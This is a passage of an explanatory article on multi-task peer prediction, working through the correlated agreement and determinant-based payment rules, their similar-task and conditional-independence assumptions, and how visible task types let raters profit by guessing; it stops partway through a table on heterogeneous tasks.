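# The similar-task and conditional-independence assumptions of multi-task peer prediction

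## How raters are paid without an answer key

Multi-task peer prediction is a way to pay people or AI models for labelling items when nobody has the right answers. An organiser gives the same item to two or more raters, compares their labels, and bases each rater's pay only on that comparison. Companies that train language models on human preferences collect labels without an answer key, as do online courses in which students grade one another's essays. Checking every label would cost as much as doing the whole job again. For some questions, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, there may be no expert who could settle the answer.

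Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the first payment rule of this sort in 2005. It worked only if the organiser already knew how the raters' opinions were correlated, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) recount in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed that requirement for two-answer questions by having each rater do several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to any finite number of answers with a rule they named correlated agreement (CA). CA is still the benchmark, for example in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns payments to participants who jointly train a model.

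Under these rules, honest work provably pays raters at least as well as anything else they could do, if certain assumptions about the tasks and the raters hold. A given labelling project may not satisfy those assumptions. They are easiest to identify by working through the payment calculation.

### Signals, reports and strategies

Suppose Alice and Bob label chatbot replies as "good" or "bad". When Alice reads a reply carefully, she forms a private view of it, called her signal. The label she submits is her report, which may differ from her signal.

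A rater's strategy is her rule for turning signals into reports. With two possible answers, only four strategies involve no randomness. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) list them in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*: report the signal, report its opposite, always report the first answer, or always report the second. Dasgupta and Ghosh showed that any other way of turning one signal into one report is a random mixture of these four, which keeps the analysis short.

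A rater who always gives the same answer doesn't need to read anything. Shnayder and colleagues call a strategy uninformed if the probability of each report is the same whatever the signal. A rater who plans to report that way has no reason to spend time acquiring a signal. The organiser most needs to make such strategies unprofitable.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays Alice and Bob whenever their labels match. But two raters who both answer "good" every time will always match. Dasgupta and Ghosh observe that, on a single task, the organiser can hardly tell such blind agreement from the agreement of two careful readers.

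The problem gets worse when one answer is much more common than the other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of messages of which only 5% are toxic, where always reporting "not toxic" can score higher than reporting the truth. Suppose each rater is right 80% of the time, on toxic and harmless messages alike, and Bob is honest. If Alice is honest too, they agree on 68% of messages. If she marks every message "not toxic" without reading it, they agree on 77%, because that is how often Bob says "not toxic". If Bob also stops reading and marks everything "not toxic", they always agree.

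Even a rater who has read the message can have a reason to misreport. Suppose Alice reads a message and thinks it is toxic. Harmless messages are so common that most of the ones she thinks are toxic are harmless ones she has misjudged, and the chance that Bob also saw "toxic" is only about 30%. To match him, she should report "not toxic". Output agreement gives an individual rater a reason to be honest only when, whichever signal she sees, her peer is most likely to have seen the same one, a condition that Zhang, Pennock and colleagues call self-dominating. This condition does not prevent two raters from both reporting without reading.

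### Charging for agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh addressed this by subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. The organiser compares Alice's and Bob's labels on the same reply, then compares her label on one reply with his label on a different one. If both of them read the replies, their labels match more often on the same reply, where they are reacting to the same thing, than across replies. If Alice always writes "good", the two match rates are equal. So the organiser pays for a match on a shared task (the bonus task) and charges for a match between two different tasks (the penalty tasks).

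In the toxic-message case, Alice now earns 0.77 − 0.77 = 0 if she labels every message "not toxic" while Bob reports honestly. If both read the messages and report honestly, she earns 0.68 − 0.646, or about 0.034, which is small but positive.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues interpret the score by comparing Alice with a stand-in who submits random labels in the same proportions as hers. Alice's score is how much more often she agrees with her peers than the stand-in would.

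### The Delta matrix and the score matrix

What should count as a match is less obvious when there are more than two possible answers. If essays are graded from 1 to 5, a rater who thinks an essay deserves a 1 has reason to expect that her peer thinks it deserves a 1 or a 2. If only identical grades count, the two raters can gain by reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves either grade. Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 peer assessments, covering 104 questions from 17 online courses. Counting only identical grades was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more.

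CA deals with this through two tables. The Delta matrix has one entry for each pair of signals:

Δ(i, j) = P(Alice sees i and Bob sees j on the same task) − P(Alice sees i) × P(Bob sees j)

The second term is how often the pair would occur if the two signals were unrelated. A positive entry therefore means the pair occurs more often than it would by chance. The score matrix, S, has a 1 wherever Δ is positive and a 0 everywhere else. On the essay scale, neighbouring grades would typically score 1, as identical grades do, and in that case a rater gains nothing by reporting a 2 as a 1.

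When there are two possible answers and the raters' signals are positively correlated, the score matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so "agreeing" means giving the same label. CA is then the same rule as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, as *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) also notes.

If the organiser cannot guess the signs of the Delta matrix's entries in advance, they can estimate them from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the tasks into two halves, estimate the matrix on each half, and use it to score the other, so no report affects the matrix used to score it. In their bound, the number of tasks needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

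### The payment, step by step

1. The organiser gives Alice and Bob at least two tasks each, with at least one in common and at least three in total.
2. The organiser picks a shared task as the bonus task, then one of Alice's remaining tasks and a different one of Bob's as the penalty tasks. The choice is random, and neither rater knows which task will serve which purpose.
3. The organiser looks up the two reports on the bonus task in the score matrix and reads off a 1 or a 0.
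4. The organiser does the same with Alice's report on her penalty task and Bob's report on his.
5. Both raters receive the first number minus the second, so 1, 0 or −1. With several bonus tasks, the organiser repeats the procedure for each and adds up the results.

In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, Alice labels tasks A and B, Bob labels B, C and D, and B is the bonus task. Both report 1 on B, which scores 1. Alice reports 0 on A, while Bob reports 0 on C and 1 on D. Her report on A matches one of his two, so the average penalty is 0.5 and each receives 0.5 on average. If both had reported 1 on every task, the penalty would have been 1 and the payment 0.

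Some later papers use a variant in which the organiser reuses Alice's report on the bonus task for the comparison with Bob's report on a different task. The average payment is unchanged if tasks are independent draws from the same distribution and each rater uses one strategy for all tasks.

### A worked example

Suppose half of the chatbot replies are truly good and half are bad, and Alice and Bob each have an 80% chance of rating a reply correctly, whether it is good or bad. The figures below are calculated from the payment rule.

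On a shared reply both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With only two answers, two wrong raters agree. They therefore match with probability 0.68, split evenly between "good" and "bad". Each rater sees "good" half the time, so any particular pair of signals would occur with probability 0.25 if the signals were unrelated. That gives the Delta matrix:

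| | Bob sees "good" | Bob sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sees "good" | 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 |
| Alice sees "bad" | 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09 | 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 |

Every row and every column adds up to zero, which is why a rater who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average. What the raters earn under different strategies follows directly:

| Strategies | Match on the bonus task | Match across the penalty tasks | Expected payment |
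|---|---|---|---|
| Both report truthfully | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always report "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One truthful, one always "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One truthful, one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

In general, if raters are right with probability p and a share h of the replies is good, truthful raters earn 2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h) per bonus task. The payment falls quickly as raters get less accurate or as one answer becomes rare. Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified formula omits the factor of 2 and would give 0.09 here. The unsimplified expression two lines above it in their derivation, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from agreement on the shared task, gives the correct 0.18.

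Reading takes effort, so Dasgupta and Ghosh multiply all payments by a constant large enough to make up for that effort. Suppose each task takes its turn as the bonus task, and Alice would need five cents to make up for the effort of reading a reply. A point must then be worth more than about 28 cents for reading to beat idle clicking. With the toxic messages, it would have to be worth about $1.46. An organiser can avoid negative payments by adding one point to each payment, which doesn't change the incentives.

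### What "informed truthful" promises

Shnayder and colleagues prove that CA is informed truthful, meaning that no pair of strategies pays more in expectation than truthful reporting by both raters, and any pair in which at least one rater ignores her signal pays strictly less. Other strategies that use the signal can tie with truthful reporting. In the last row of the table, for example, both raters reverse every label and still earn 0.18. Shnayder and colleagues are not very concerned about this strategy, since it takes coordination and gains the raters nothing.

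The guarantee of truthful reporting applies to average payments and assumes that a score's value to a rater is proportional to the score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out that the guarantee may fail if an organiser instead pays a bonus to everyone who scores above a cutoff.

### Confusion matrices and the Dawid-Skene model

The Delta matrix describes pairs of signals and makes no mention of a true answer. The worked example did start from one, and it needed some account of how raters go wrong. The usual account is a confusion matrix, a table that gives a rater's probability of each signal for each true answer. Alice's has two rows:

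| True answer | Sees "good" | Sees "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate individual error rates in patient records when the patient's true response was not available. In the model now named after them, each rater has one confusion matrix that holds for every task, and the raters' signals are independent of one another given the true answer. Different raters may have different matrices. The worked example is a much simpler special case, in which a single number, 80%, describes a rater completely. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) says this is usually called the "one-coin model". The example also gave both raters the same matrix, which *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) treats as the opposite extreme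 from Dawid and Skene's separate matrix for each judge.

### What the example took for granted

The figure of 0.18 depends on three assumptions, and each of them entered at a definite point in the arithmetic.

The 0.50 charge on the penalty tasks assumes that the tasks are similar. This means that before Alice reads the replies, she expects the same odds of "good" for each one, and that the replies are independent draws. Their true answers may differ, but nothing visible in advance, such as the topic, can be used to predict them. Feng and colleagues call this formal assumption "a priori similar tasks".

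The match rate of 0.68 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2. This calculation is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the truth. For example, if a reply is in fact bad, learning that Alice rated it good must not change the probability that Bob did too.

The example used the same 80% for both raters and both answers, so Alice and Bob erred in the same way. Real raters often differ, with some lenient and others harsh. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) adapts CA to such raters by sorting them into clusters.

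## Which guarantee needs which assumption

CA's guarantee that honest reporting pays best depends on similar tasks, but it holds even if raters all make the same mistakes. Independent errors matter when an organiser wants to use a rater's score to measure the quality of her labels. Papers often list the two assumptions together. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) calls both "always required" for multi-task mechanisms. That is right for the paper's purpose of finding the most accurate forecasters, but too strong for CA's truthfulness guarantee, as the proof shows.

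### The assumptions, stated exactly

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) counts tasks as a priori similar only if each rater has the same expectations of every task, about the other raters' signals as well as her own. Two raters may disagree, so Alice may expect 30% of replies to be good and Bob 60%, as long as each expects the same of every reply.

*Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) states the similar-task assumption as a formula, in which a single unknown joint distribution generates all the raters' signals on every task. The tasks must therefore match in how often raters' signals agree, as well as in the share of "good" signals. If raters expect to agree more often about recipes than about legal advice, the tasks are not similar.

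Independence across tasks means that the signals on one task carry no information about the signals on another. Kong states this assumption separately, while Kong and Schoenebeck include it in the definition of similar tasks.

*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2021) observes that the literature always assumes a rater's report on a task can depend only on her own signal for that task. This assumption excludes raters who talk to each other and raters who change one label because of what they saw on other tasks.

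Many papers also assume that each rater uses the same strategy on every task. Under CA, an organiser can get the same effect by shuffling the tasks separately for each rater. Shnayder and colleagues prove that a rater who then switches strategies between tasks earns, on average, what she would earn by mixing those strategies on every task. If Alice reads the first half of her replies and marks the rest "good", she can expect the same pay as if she had tossed a coin before each reply to decide whether to read it.

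Conditional independence is the assumption that raters' signals are independent given the true answer. Kong introduces it only in the second half of the paper, where the true answer first appears.

The assumption of identical raters means that swapping Alice and Bob leaves the joint distribution of their signals unchanged. Shnayder and colleagues adopt it to simplify their presentation and call it "exchangeability", which is unrelated to exchangeable tasks. Kong drops it, so Alice seeing good while Bob sees bad may be more common than the reverse.

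### The CA proof, line by line

Let F(i) be the report Alice makes when she sees signal i, and G(j) the report Bob makes when he sees j. We don't need to consider randomized strategies separately, because some pair of deterministic strategies always pays at least as well.

The average score on the bonus task minus the average score on the penalty tasks is then:

payment = Σ P(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)) − Σ P(Alice sees i) × P(Bob sees j) × S(F(i), G(j))

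The similar-task assumption is needed twice. First, the same P(i, j) must describe the bonus task whichever task the organiser picks. Second, the penalty tasks must have the same probability of each signal as the bonus task, and must also be independent of each other, or the second sum would not equal the agreement expected by chance. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) instead gives each task its own joint distribution, for raters who can see what type of task they have.

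Subtracting one sum from the other leaves the Delta matrix:

payment = Σ Δ(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j))

The score matrix contains only ones and zeros. Whatever the raters report, each entry of the Delta matrix therefore counts either in full or not at all. They could do no better than to count every positive entry and leave out every negative one:

payment ≤ sum of the positive entries of Δ

Honest raters reach this limit because they report i and j as they saw them, and S(i, j) is 1 exactly where Δ(i, j) is positive. In the example with raters who are right 80% of the time, the two positive entries are 0.09 each, which add up to the payment of 0.18.

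A rater who always gives the same report earns nothing on average, because each row and column of the Delta matrix sums to zero. Honest raters earn more on average unless their signals are independent.

This argument does not involve a true answer. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) likewise sets up the standard model with pairs of signals drawn from an unknown joint distribution and no true answer. The proof is the same whether Alice and Bob agree because both recognise good replies or because both learned the same wrong rule. According to Zheng and colleagues, CA requires the organiser to know something about how the raters' signals are correlated, while certain other mechanisms assume conditional independence given the true answer.

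The proof does use a different kind of conditional independence, which requires that, given Alice's signal, her report carries no further information about Bob's. An organiser can largely secure this by keeping raters from communicating, but two raters who have never met can still be fooled by the same reply.

The proof also doesn't require identical raters or shared beliefs. Alice's and Bob's odds can differ, because the score matrix depends only on the signs in the Delta matrix. But an organiser who uses one score matrix for everybody needs those signs to be the same for every pair of raters. With two possible answers and the usual score matrix, this means every pair's answers must be positively correlated.

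### Raters who perceive only length

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Alice and Bob both perceive every long answer as good and every short one as bad, and they report this honestly. They always match on the bonus task and match half the time across the penalty tasks, so each earns 0.50. This is the most any pair can earn when there are two possible ratings, and almost three times what the careful raters earned. The proof still holds, so honest reporting is optimal, but the payment does not measure quality.

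The situation is worse when raters can choose what to look at. Kong and Schoenebeck describe students who grade essays and can check an essay's length, its writing or its quality. Half of the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Good essays are well written 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, while length is unrelated to either. A student who checks length is always right about it. One who checks the writing is right about the writing 90% of the time, and one who reads for quality is right about quality 70% of the time. From these figures, CA would pay as follows:

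| | Bob reads for quality | Bob checks writing | Bob checks length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice reads for quality | 0.08 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Alice checks writing | 0.096 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Alice checks length | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Two students who check length earn more than six times as much as two who read for quality. For most students in the example, reading for quality also takes ten times as much effort as checking length. Even if Bob reads for quality, Alice earns slightly more by checking the writing.

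Under conditional independence, every signal the students could obtain would be independent given the essay's quality, so a signal could earn more only by being more informative about quality. Two students who checked length would earn nothing, because length is unrelated to quality. Two who checked the writing would earn about 0.115 instead of 0.32. That is still more than the 0.08 for reading for quality, because in this example the writing check identifies good and bad essays correctly 74% of the time, compared with 70% for reading for quality.

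Without conditional independence, the organiser needs another reason to think that raters earn the most by doing the work. One sufficient condition, from Shnayder and colleagues, is that the positive entries of the Delta matrix add up to more for the intended signal than for any other signal the raters could use. This is hard to check because the organiser must first think of those other signals.

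### Reading a score as accuracy

Conditional independence links payments to the truth through a short formula. With two answers, let h be the share of replies that are good. Let d be a rater's chance of seeing "good" when the reply is good, minus her chance of seeing "good" when it is bad. For a rater who is right 80% of the time on both, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If errors are independent given the truth, then:

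Δ(good, good) = h(1 − h) × d(Alice) × d(Bob)

The CA payment is twice the size of this entry. Suppose the organiser compares both Alice and Carol with Bob. Since h and Bob's d are the same in both comparisons, the rater with the more informative signal is paid more. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, for two-answer questions, CA payments rank raters by how informative their reports are about the truth, provided the raters are honest, all do the same tasks, and there are enough tasks and raters.

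A rater can be informative without being accurate, though. Suppose 90% of replies are good, and Carol is right about 95% of the good ones and 65% of the bad ones. She is right 92% of the time overall, while Alice is right 80% of the time. Both have a d of 0.6, so CA pays them the same. CA would also pay a rater who is always wrong as much as one who is always right.

If errors are not independent, another term appears:

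Δ(good, good) = h(1 − h) × d(Alice) × d(Bob) + the average covariance of their signals given the truth

Raters who perceive only length have d = 0, so their entire payment comes from the added term. An organiser who sees only the payment cannot tell how much of it comes from each term.

Scores can still be useful when nobody knows whether the assumptions hold. Wang and colleagues tried five peer prediction scores, including CA, on 14 sets of human forecasts whose outcomes were later known. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top-scoring tenth of forecasters, or of the top ten if that was more people. These averages were more consistently accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. The result is encouraging for forecasting, but people paid to rate long answers may have more reason to rely on a shared shortcut than forecasters who study world events.

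### Learning error rates from reports

An organiser may also want to estimate each rater's confusion matrix to correct the labels. The formula above makes this possible with three raters and independent errors. Multiplying the Alice–Bob entry by the Alice–Carol entry and dividing by the Bob–Carol entry gives h(1 − h) × d(Alice)². If all three entries are 0.09 and the organiser knows that half the replies are good, then Alice's d is 0.6. If she is equally accurate on good and bad replies, she is right 80% of the time.

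Now suppose each of the three is right 80% of the time, but any two of them are wrong together on 11% of replies, compared with 4% if they were independent. All three entries rise to 0.16, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 90% instead of 80%. If the shared errors are as common on good replies as on bad ones, three independent raters with 90% accuracy would produce each pattern of labels as often as these three do, so more tasks would not reveal the mistake.

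The mistake carries over into any payment that uses the estimates. Wang and colleagues describe surrogate scoring, which scores a forecast against a noisy answer taken from other forecasters and corrects for that answer's error rates. The correction is exact if the error rates are right, but the method for learning them assumes both similar tasks and conditional independence. If the organiser corrects for 10% errors when the real rate is 20%, the corrected score averages 87.5% of the score against the truth plus 12.5% of the score against the wrong answer.

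### Exchangeable tasks and unknown batches

Labelling work often arrives in batches, and one batch may come from a weaker chatbot than another. If nobody knows which chatbot produced a batch and the order within the batch carries no information, its tasks are exchangeable. They are not independent, because after ten bad replies Alice has reason to expect the next to be bad too.

Let θ stand for whatever differs between batches. Once θ is fixed, the tasks in a batch are independent, and the earlier calculation applies with that batch's own Delta matrix, Δθ. Alice does not know θ, so her expected payment is an average over the batches she might have received:

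payment = Σ Δ̄(i, j) × S(F(i), G(j)), where Δ̄ is the average of Δθ over batches

Each row and column of every Δθ sums to zero, so the same is true of Δ̄. The rest of the proof works with Δ̄ in place of Δ. CA therefore does not need fully independent tasks if the bonus and penalty tasks come from the same batch and the score matrix follows the signs of Δ̄.

An organiser who combines all the batches before working out how common each signal is gets a different matrix:

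pooled Δ(i, j) = Δ̄(i, j) + covariance, across batches, of P(Alice sees i) and P(Bob sees j)

The added term is positive if the batches where Alice often sees i are also those where Bob often sees j. In the two-answer case, if errors are independent given the truth and each rater's confusion matrix is the same in every batch, the term equals the variance of h across batches times d(Alice) × d(Bob). This product has the same sign as Δ̄, so the added term cannot change a sign.

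With three answers, pooling can reverse a sign. Suppose raters label each reply "factual error", "reasoning error" or "no error". Half of the batches contain errors in 90% of replies and the other half in 10%, with both types of error equally common. Raters always notice whether there is an error, but each independently mistakes its type 20% of the time. The entry for "Alice sees a factual error, Bob sees a reasoning error" is then:

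| Calculated from | Entry |
|---|---|
| A batch with 90% errors | −0.0585 |
| A batch with 10% errors | +0.0135 |
| The average within batches | −0.0225 |
| All batches pooled | +0.0175 |

If the organiser uses the pooled signs, the two error labels count as agreeing, so raters earn nothing extra for telling factual errors from reasoning errors.

The positive entry in the batch with 10% errors causes a separate problem, even if the organiser uses the correct average. Two raters who notice that errors are rare in their batch could both report every error as factual, and each would gain 0.027 per bonus task. The proof excludes this by assuming that each report depends only on the signal for that task. Alice can learn nothing about the current task from her other signals if tasks are independent, but if tasks are merely exchangeable, she can use those signals to infer what sort of batch she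 has. An organiser with large batches can remove this opportunity by estimating a separate score matrix for each batch.

### The determinant-based mechanism

Kong's mechanism does not use a score matrix. With C possible answers, two raters label at least 2C of the same tasks, so four tasks are enough for a yes-or-no question. The organiser divides the tasks into two groups and, for each group, makes a table of how often each pair of reports occurred. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. For a yes-or-no question, a table's determinant is the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. In Kong's example, the determinants are −6 and −4, so the payment is 24. Two raters with opposite tastes can thus earn a positive payment without any adjustment by the organiser.

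On average, the payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the raters' joint distribution. For two raters who are each right 80% of the time, that determinant is 0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09, which equals the entry in the Delta matrix. If Alice misreports, she multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1. Her expected payment falls unless that number is 1 or −1, which happens when she is honest or only swaps labels. Honest reporting is therefore optimal whatever Bob does, which is a stronger guarantee than CA's.

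This argument requires similar tasks, independence across tasks and the same strategy on every task. Shuffling does not guarantee that raters use the same strategy, because the payment multiplies counts from different tasks. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) therefore studies raters who choose all their reports based on all their signals. The argument still holds with an unknown batch-level parameter if raters use one strategy throughout, because misreporting then shrinks the determinant by the same factor in every batch.

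The mechanism needs the determinant of the joint distribution to be non-zero; otherwise honest raters earn nothing on average. It does not need identical raters, shared beliefs or conditional independence given the truth. However, it cannot compare raters who have different numbers of possible answers. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) extends this limit to other mechanisms by showing that, if unrelated reports earn zero on average, no mechanism with an equally strong guarantee and a finite number of tasks can pay both such raters anything but zero on average.

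To connect payments with the truth, Kong adds conditional independence and requires at least three informative raters. The difference between two raters' expected payments is then proportional to the difference in how informative their reports are about the true answer. The third rater is necessary because comparing two raters with each other adds the same amount to both their payments, so only a comparison with somebody else can show which of them is more informative.

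The table sets each guarantee against the assumptions it needs.

| Guarantee | Tasks | Reports | Errors independent given the truth? | Identical raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA: no strategies pay more than honesty by all, and ignoring the signal pays less | Similar; exchangeable within a batch is enough | Depend only on the rater's signal for that task | No | No, but pairs that share a score matrix need the same signs in the Delta matrix |
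| Determinant-based mechanism: honesty is optimal whatever others do | Similar; exchangeable within a batch is enough | As for CA, with one strategy for all tasks | No | No |
| CA payments rank raters by informativeness (two answers) | Similar and independent | Honest | Yes | No |
| Determinant-based payments rank raters by informativeness | Similar and independent | One strategy for all tasks | Yes, with at least three informative raters | No |
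| The organiser can learn error rates from reports | Similar and independent | Honest | Yes | No |
| A shared signal earns nothing unless it is informative about the truth | Similar and independent | Depend only on the rater's signal for that task | Yes, for every signal raters could obtain | No |

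## When raters can tell tasks apart in advance

Suppose Alice and Bob report whether places in a city serve wine. Most restaurants do and most cafés don't, so both raters can guess most of the answers without checking a menu. "Restaurant" and "café" are task types, meaning features that raters can see before doing the work and that predict the answer. They break the similar-task assumption because Alice no longer expects the same odds of "yes" on every task. With unknown batches, a rater had to infer what sort of batch she had from her other signals, whereas here she knows the task's type as soon as she sees the name of the place.

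Many designs still assume that there are no such types. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes independent and identically distributed tasks in a scoring method for prediction competitions. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) defends the assumption for language models by arguing that they face structurally identical tasks, with "no task-specific information to adapt to". That is plausible if all the tasks come from one narrow source, but a model that labels a mixture of medical and cooking questions can tell the two kinds apart by reading the first line.

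### Looking for task types

An organiser can first list what a rater sees before starting work, such as the topic, source, length and language, and then compare how often each label occurs for different values of each feature. In a pilot with 200 restaurants, 200 cafés and one label per place, a gap in a label's frequency of less than about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Adding places narrows this margin more reliably than adding raters, because two raters at the same restaurant are judging the same wine list.

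Raters in the pilot should get a flat rate. If their pay rewards guessing the label from the task's type, they may do so, and their labels will then exaggerate the difference between types.

A gap in frequencies doesn't show whether guessing would pay. To find out, the organiser can invent a rater who sees nothing but the feature:

1. Split the tasks into two halves. In one half, find the most common label for each type.
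2. In the other half, give the imaginary rater that label on every task of the type, and calculate what the payment rule would pay her against the real raters.
3. Compare the result with what the real raters earn.

If the imaginary rater earns more than the real ones, raters lose money by reading the tasks. With only a few types, it is worth trying every way of assigning a label to each type, because the most common label isn't always the most profitable one. Raters can also combine features, so a project with many features could train a simple classifier on them to serve as the imaginary rater.

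This test can miss a problem when types have the same label frequencies but differ in how often raters agree, for example because one type is harder. Comparing the types' Delta matrices would reveal the difference. The test also assumes that the other raters are honest, so it doesn't show what raters could earn if they all guessed from the type.

### How types break the payment

Suppose half of the places are restaurants and half are cafés, and that 90% of the restaurants and 10% of the cafés serve wine. Alice and Bob each judge a place correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the truth. The figures below are calculated from the payment rules for a job with many tasks.

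An honest rater says "yes" for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of restaurants and for 26% of cafés. Two honest raters match on 68% of places. If the organiser draws the penalty tasks from all places together, each rater says "yes" half the time, so they match on 50% of the penalty comparisons. Honest reporting therefore pays 0.18, the same as in the earlier example without task types, so an organiser who looks only at the average payment would not notice the problem.

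Suppose Alice stops opening menus and says "yes" for every restaurant and "no" for every café. She matches an honest Bob on 74% of places and still matches him on half of the penalty comparisons. She earns 0.24, a third more than she would by reading the menus and reporting honestly. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, because Alice gains by abandoning it while everyone else remains honest.

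Alice should ignore the menu even if she has already read it. Suppose she reads a menu and concludes that the restaurant serves no wine. There is still a 62% chance that Bob saw "yes", since nearly all restaurants serve wine and Alice is sometimes wrong. Reporting "yes" earns her about 0.12 on average, and reporting "no" loses her the same amount.

Consider two equally common types with opposite usual answers, each right with probability h. If raters are right with probability p, Alice earns (2p − 1)²/2 by reading and (2p − 1)(h − 1/2) by guessing. She earns more by guessing whenever h is greater than p, meaning the type predicts the truth better than she can, and this condition is more easily met when raters are less accurate.

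If both raters guess from the type, they always match on the bonus task and match half the time across the penalty tasks. Each earns 0.50, as did the raters who perceived only length. This figure doesn't depend on h. Any visible feature that splits the tasks in half would work, even one unrelated to wine, but a feature that predicts the answer gives raters an obvious convention to follow without discussing it.

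The types also account for most of what honest raters earn. Of the 0.18, about 0.115 comes from both raters saying "yes" more often for restaurants than for cafés, which they could do without reading the menu. Only about 0.065 comes from agreement beyond what the type would predict.

Kong's determinant-based mechanism has the same weakness, despite its stronger guarantee for similar tasks. In the wine example, Alice raises her expected payment by 78% if she guesses from the type while Bob is honest. If both guess, they earn almost eight times as much as honest raters.

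Types can be seen as a case of raters knowing more than they can report. Alice sees whether a place is a restaurant or a café and whether it seems to serve wine, so her information has four possible values, but she can only say "yes" or "no". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* studies raters who have finely graded impressions but only two permitted answers. For several well-known mechanisms, most equilibria that exist with two-valued signals disappear when the signals are richer.

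### Drawing penalty tasks from the same type

The simplest fix is to stratify, comparing restaurants only with restaurants and cafés only with cafés. If the bonus task is a restaurant, the organiser picks both penalty tasks from the raters' other restaurants. Two raters who say "yes" for every restaurant then match on every penalty comparison as well as the bonus task, and earn 0. Alice also earns 0 if she guesses and Bob is honest.

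Honest raters still match on 68% of bonus tasks, but they now also match on 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5% of the penalty comparisons, so they earn about 0.065. Reading the menu is again the best strategy, but it earns little more than a third of what it did before.

Stratifying works even if raters use a different strategy for each type. Each type becomes a job with its own Delta matrix and score matrix, and CA's proof applies to each job separately. If Alice is honest about restaurants and clicks "no" for every café, she earns the honest payment on restaurants and nothing on cafés.

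Because the incentive is weaker, a point must be worth more to justify the effort. If looking at a menu takes five cents' worth of effort, a point must be worth more than about 77 cents, compared with 28 cents in the example without types. Individual payments also become less informative about whether a rater did the work. If every bonus task has its own pair of penalty tasks, Alice would need about 430 bonus tasks before her expected average payment was two standard deviations above zero, compared with about 58 without types. The organiser can reduce this noise by averaging over many penalty comparisons for each bonus task.

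Stratifying also requires enough tasks to meet CA's minimum within each type. If the organiser has to estimate the score matrix, they also need enough reports to estimate it for each type. Estimation is less of a problem with two possible answers, because the usual score matrix works if raters' signals are positively correlated within every type.

Finer types make all of this harder. If the organiser keeps splitting types until 99% of the places in a type serve wine, honest raters who are right 80% of the time earn only 0.007 per bonus task, because an honest label adds little to what the type already reveals.

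Sometimes the organiser can hide the feature from raters instead. If raters don't know which chatbot wrote a reply, they can't guess from the chatbot's reputation, and the organiser can draw penalty tasks from all the replies. This doesn't work when the feature is part of the question. For example, a rater can't find out whether a place serves wine without also learning what kind of place it is.

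### A mechanism for heterogeneous tasks

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* introduces correlated agreement for heterogeneous tasks (CAH), a mechanism that allows the penalty tasks to differ from the bonus task and adjusts the score matrix to account for the difference. The motivation was a maps platform where users answer many questions about a place, such as whether it is noisy or has wheelchair access.

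A three-task example shows why the score matrix has to change. Each task has its own joint distribution of signals:

| | Both see "yes" | One sees "yes", the other "no" | Both see "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Suppose the organiser calculates an ordinary Delta matrix for each task and uses the bonus task's score matrix for the whole payment. Matching answers count as agreement on tasks 1 and 3, but different answers count as agreement on task 2 because the raters' signals there are slightly negatively correlated.

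The penalty tasks then subtract the wrong amount. When task 2 is the bonus task, honest raters give different answers on it 28% of the time, but they differ 47% of the time across tasks 1 and 3, only because "yes" is less common there. Honest work therefore earns −0.19 on task 2. The first two columns of payments below match the paper's figures, and the last two come from applying CAH to the same distributions.

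| Bonus task | CA: both honest | CA: Alice always "no", Bob honest | CAH: both honest | CAH: Alice always "no", Bob honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.022 | 0.11 | 0.121 | 0 |
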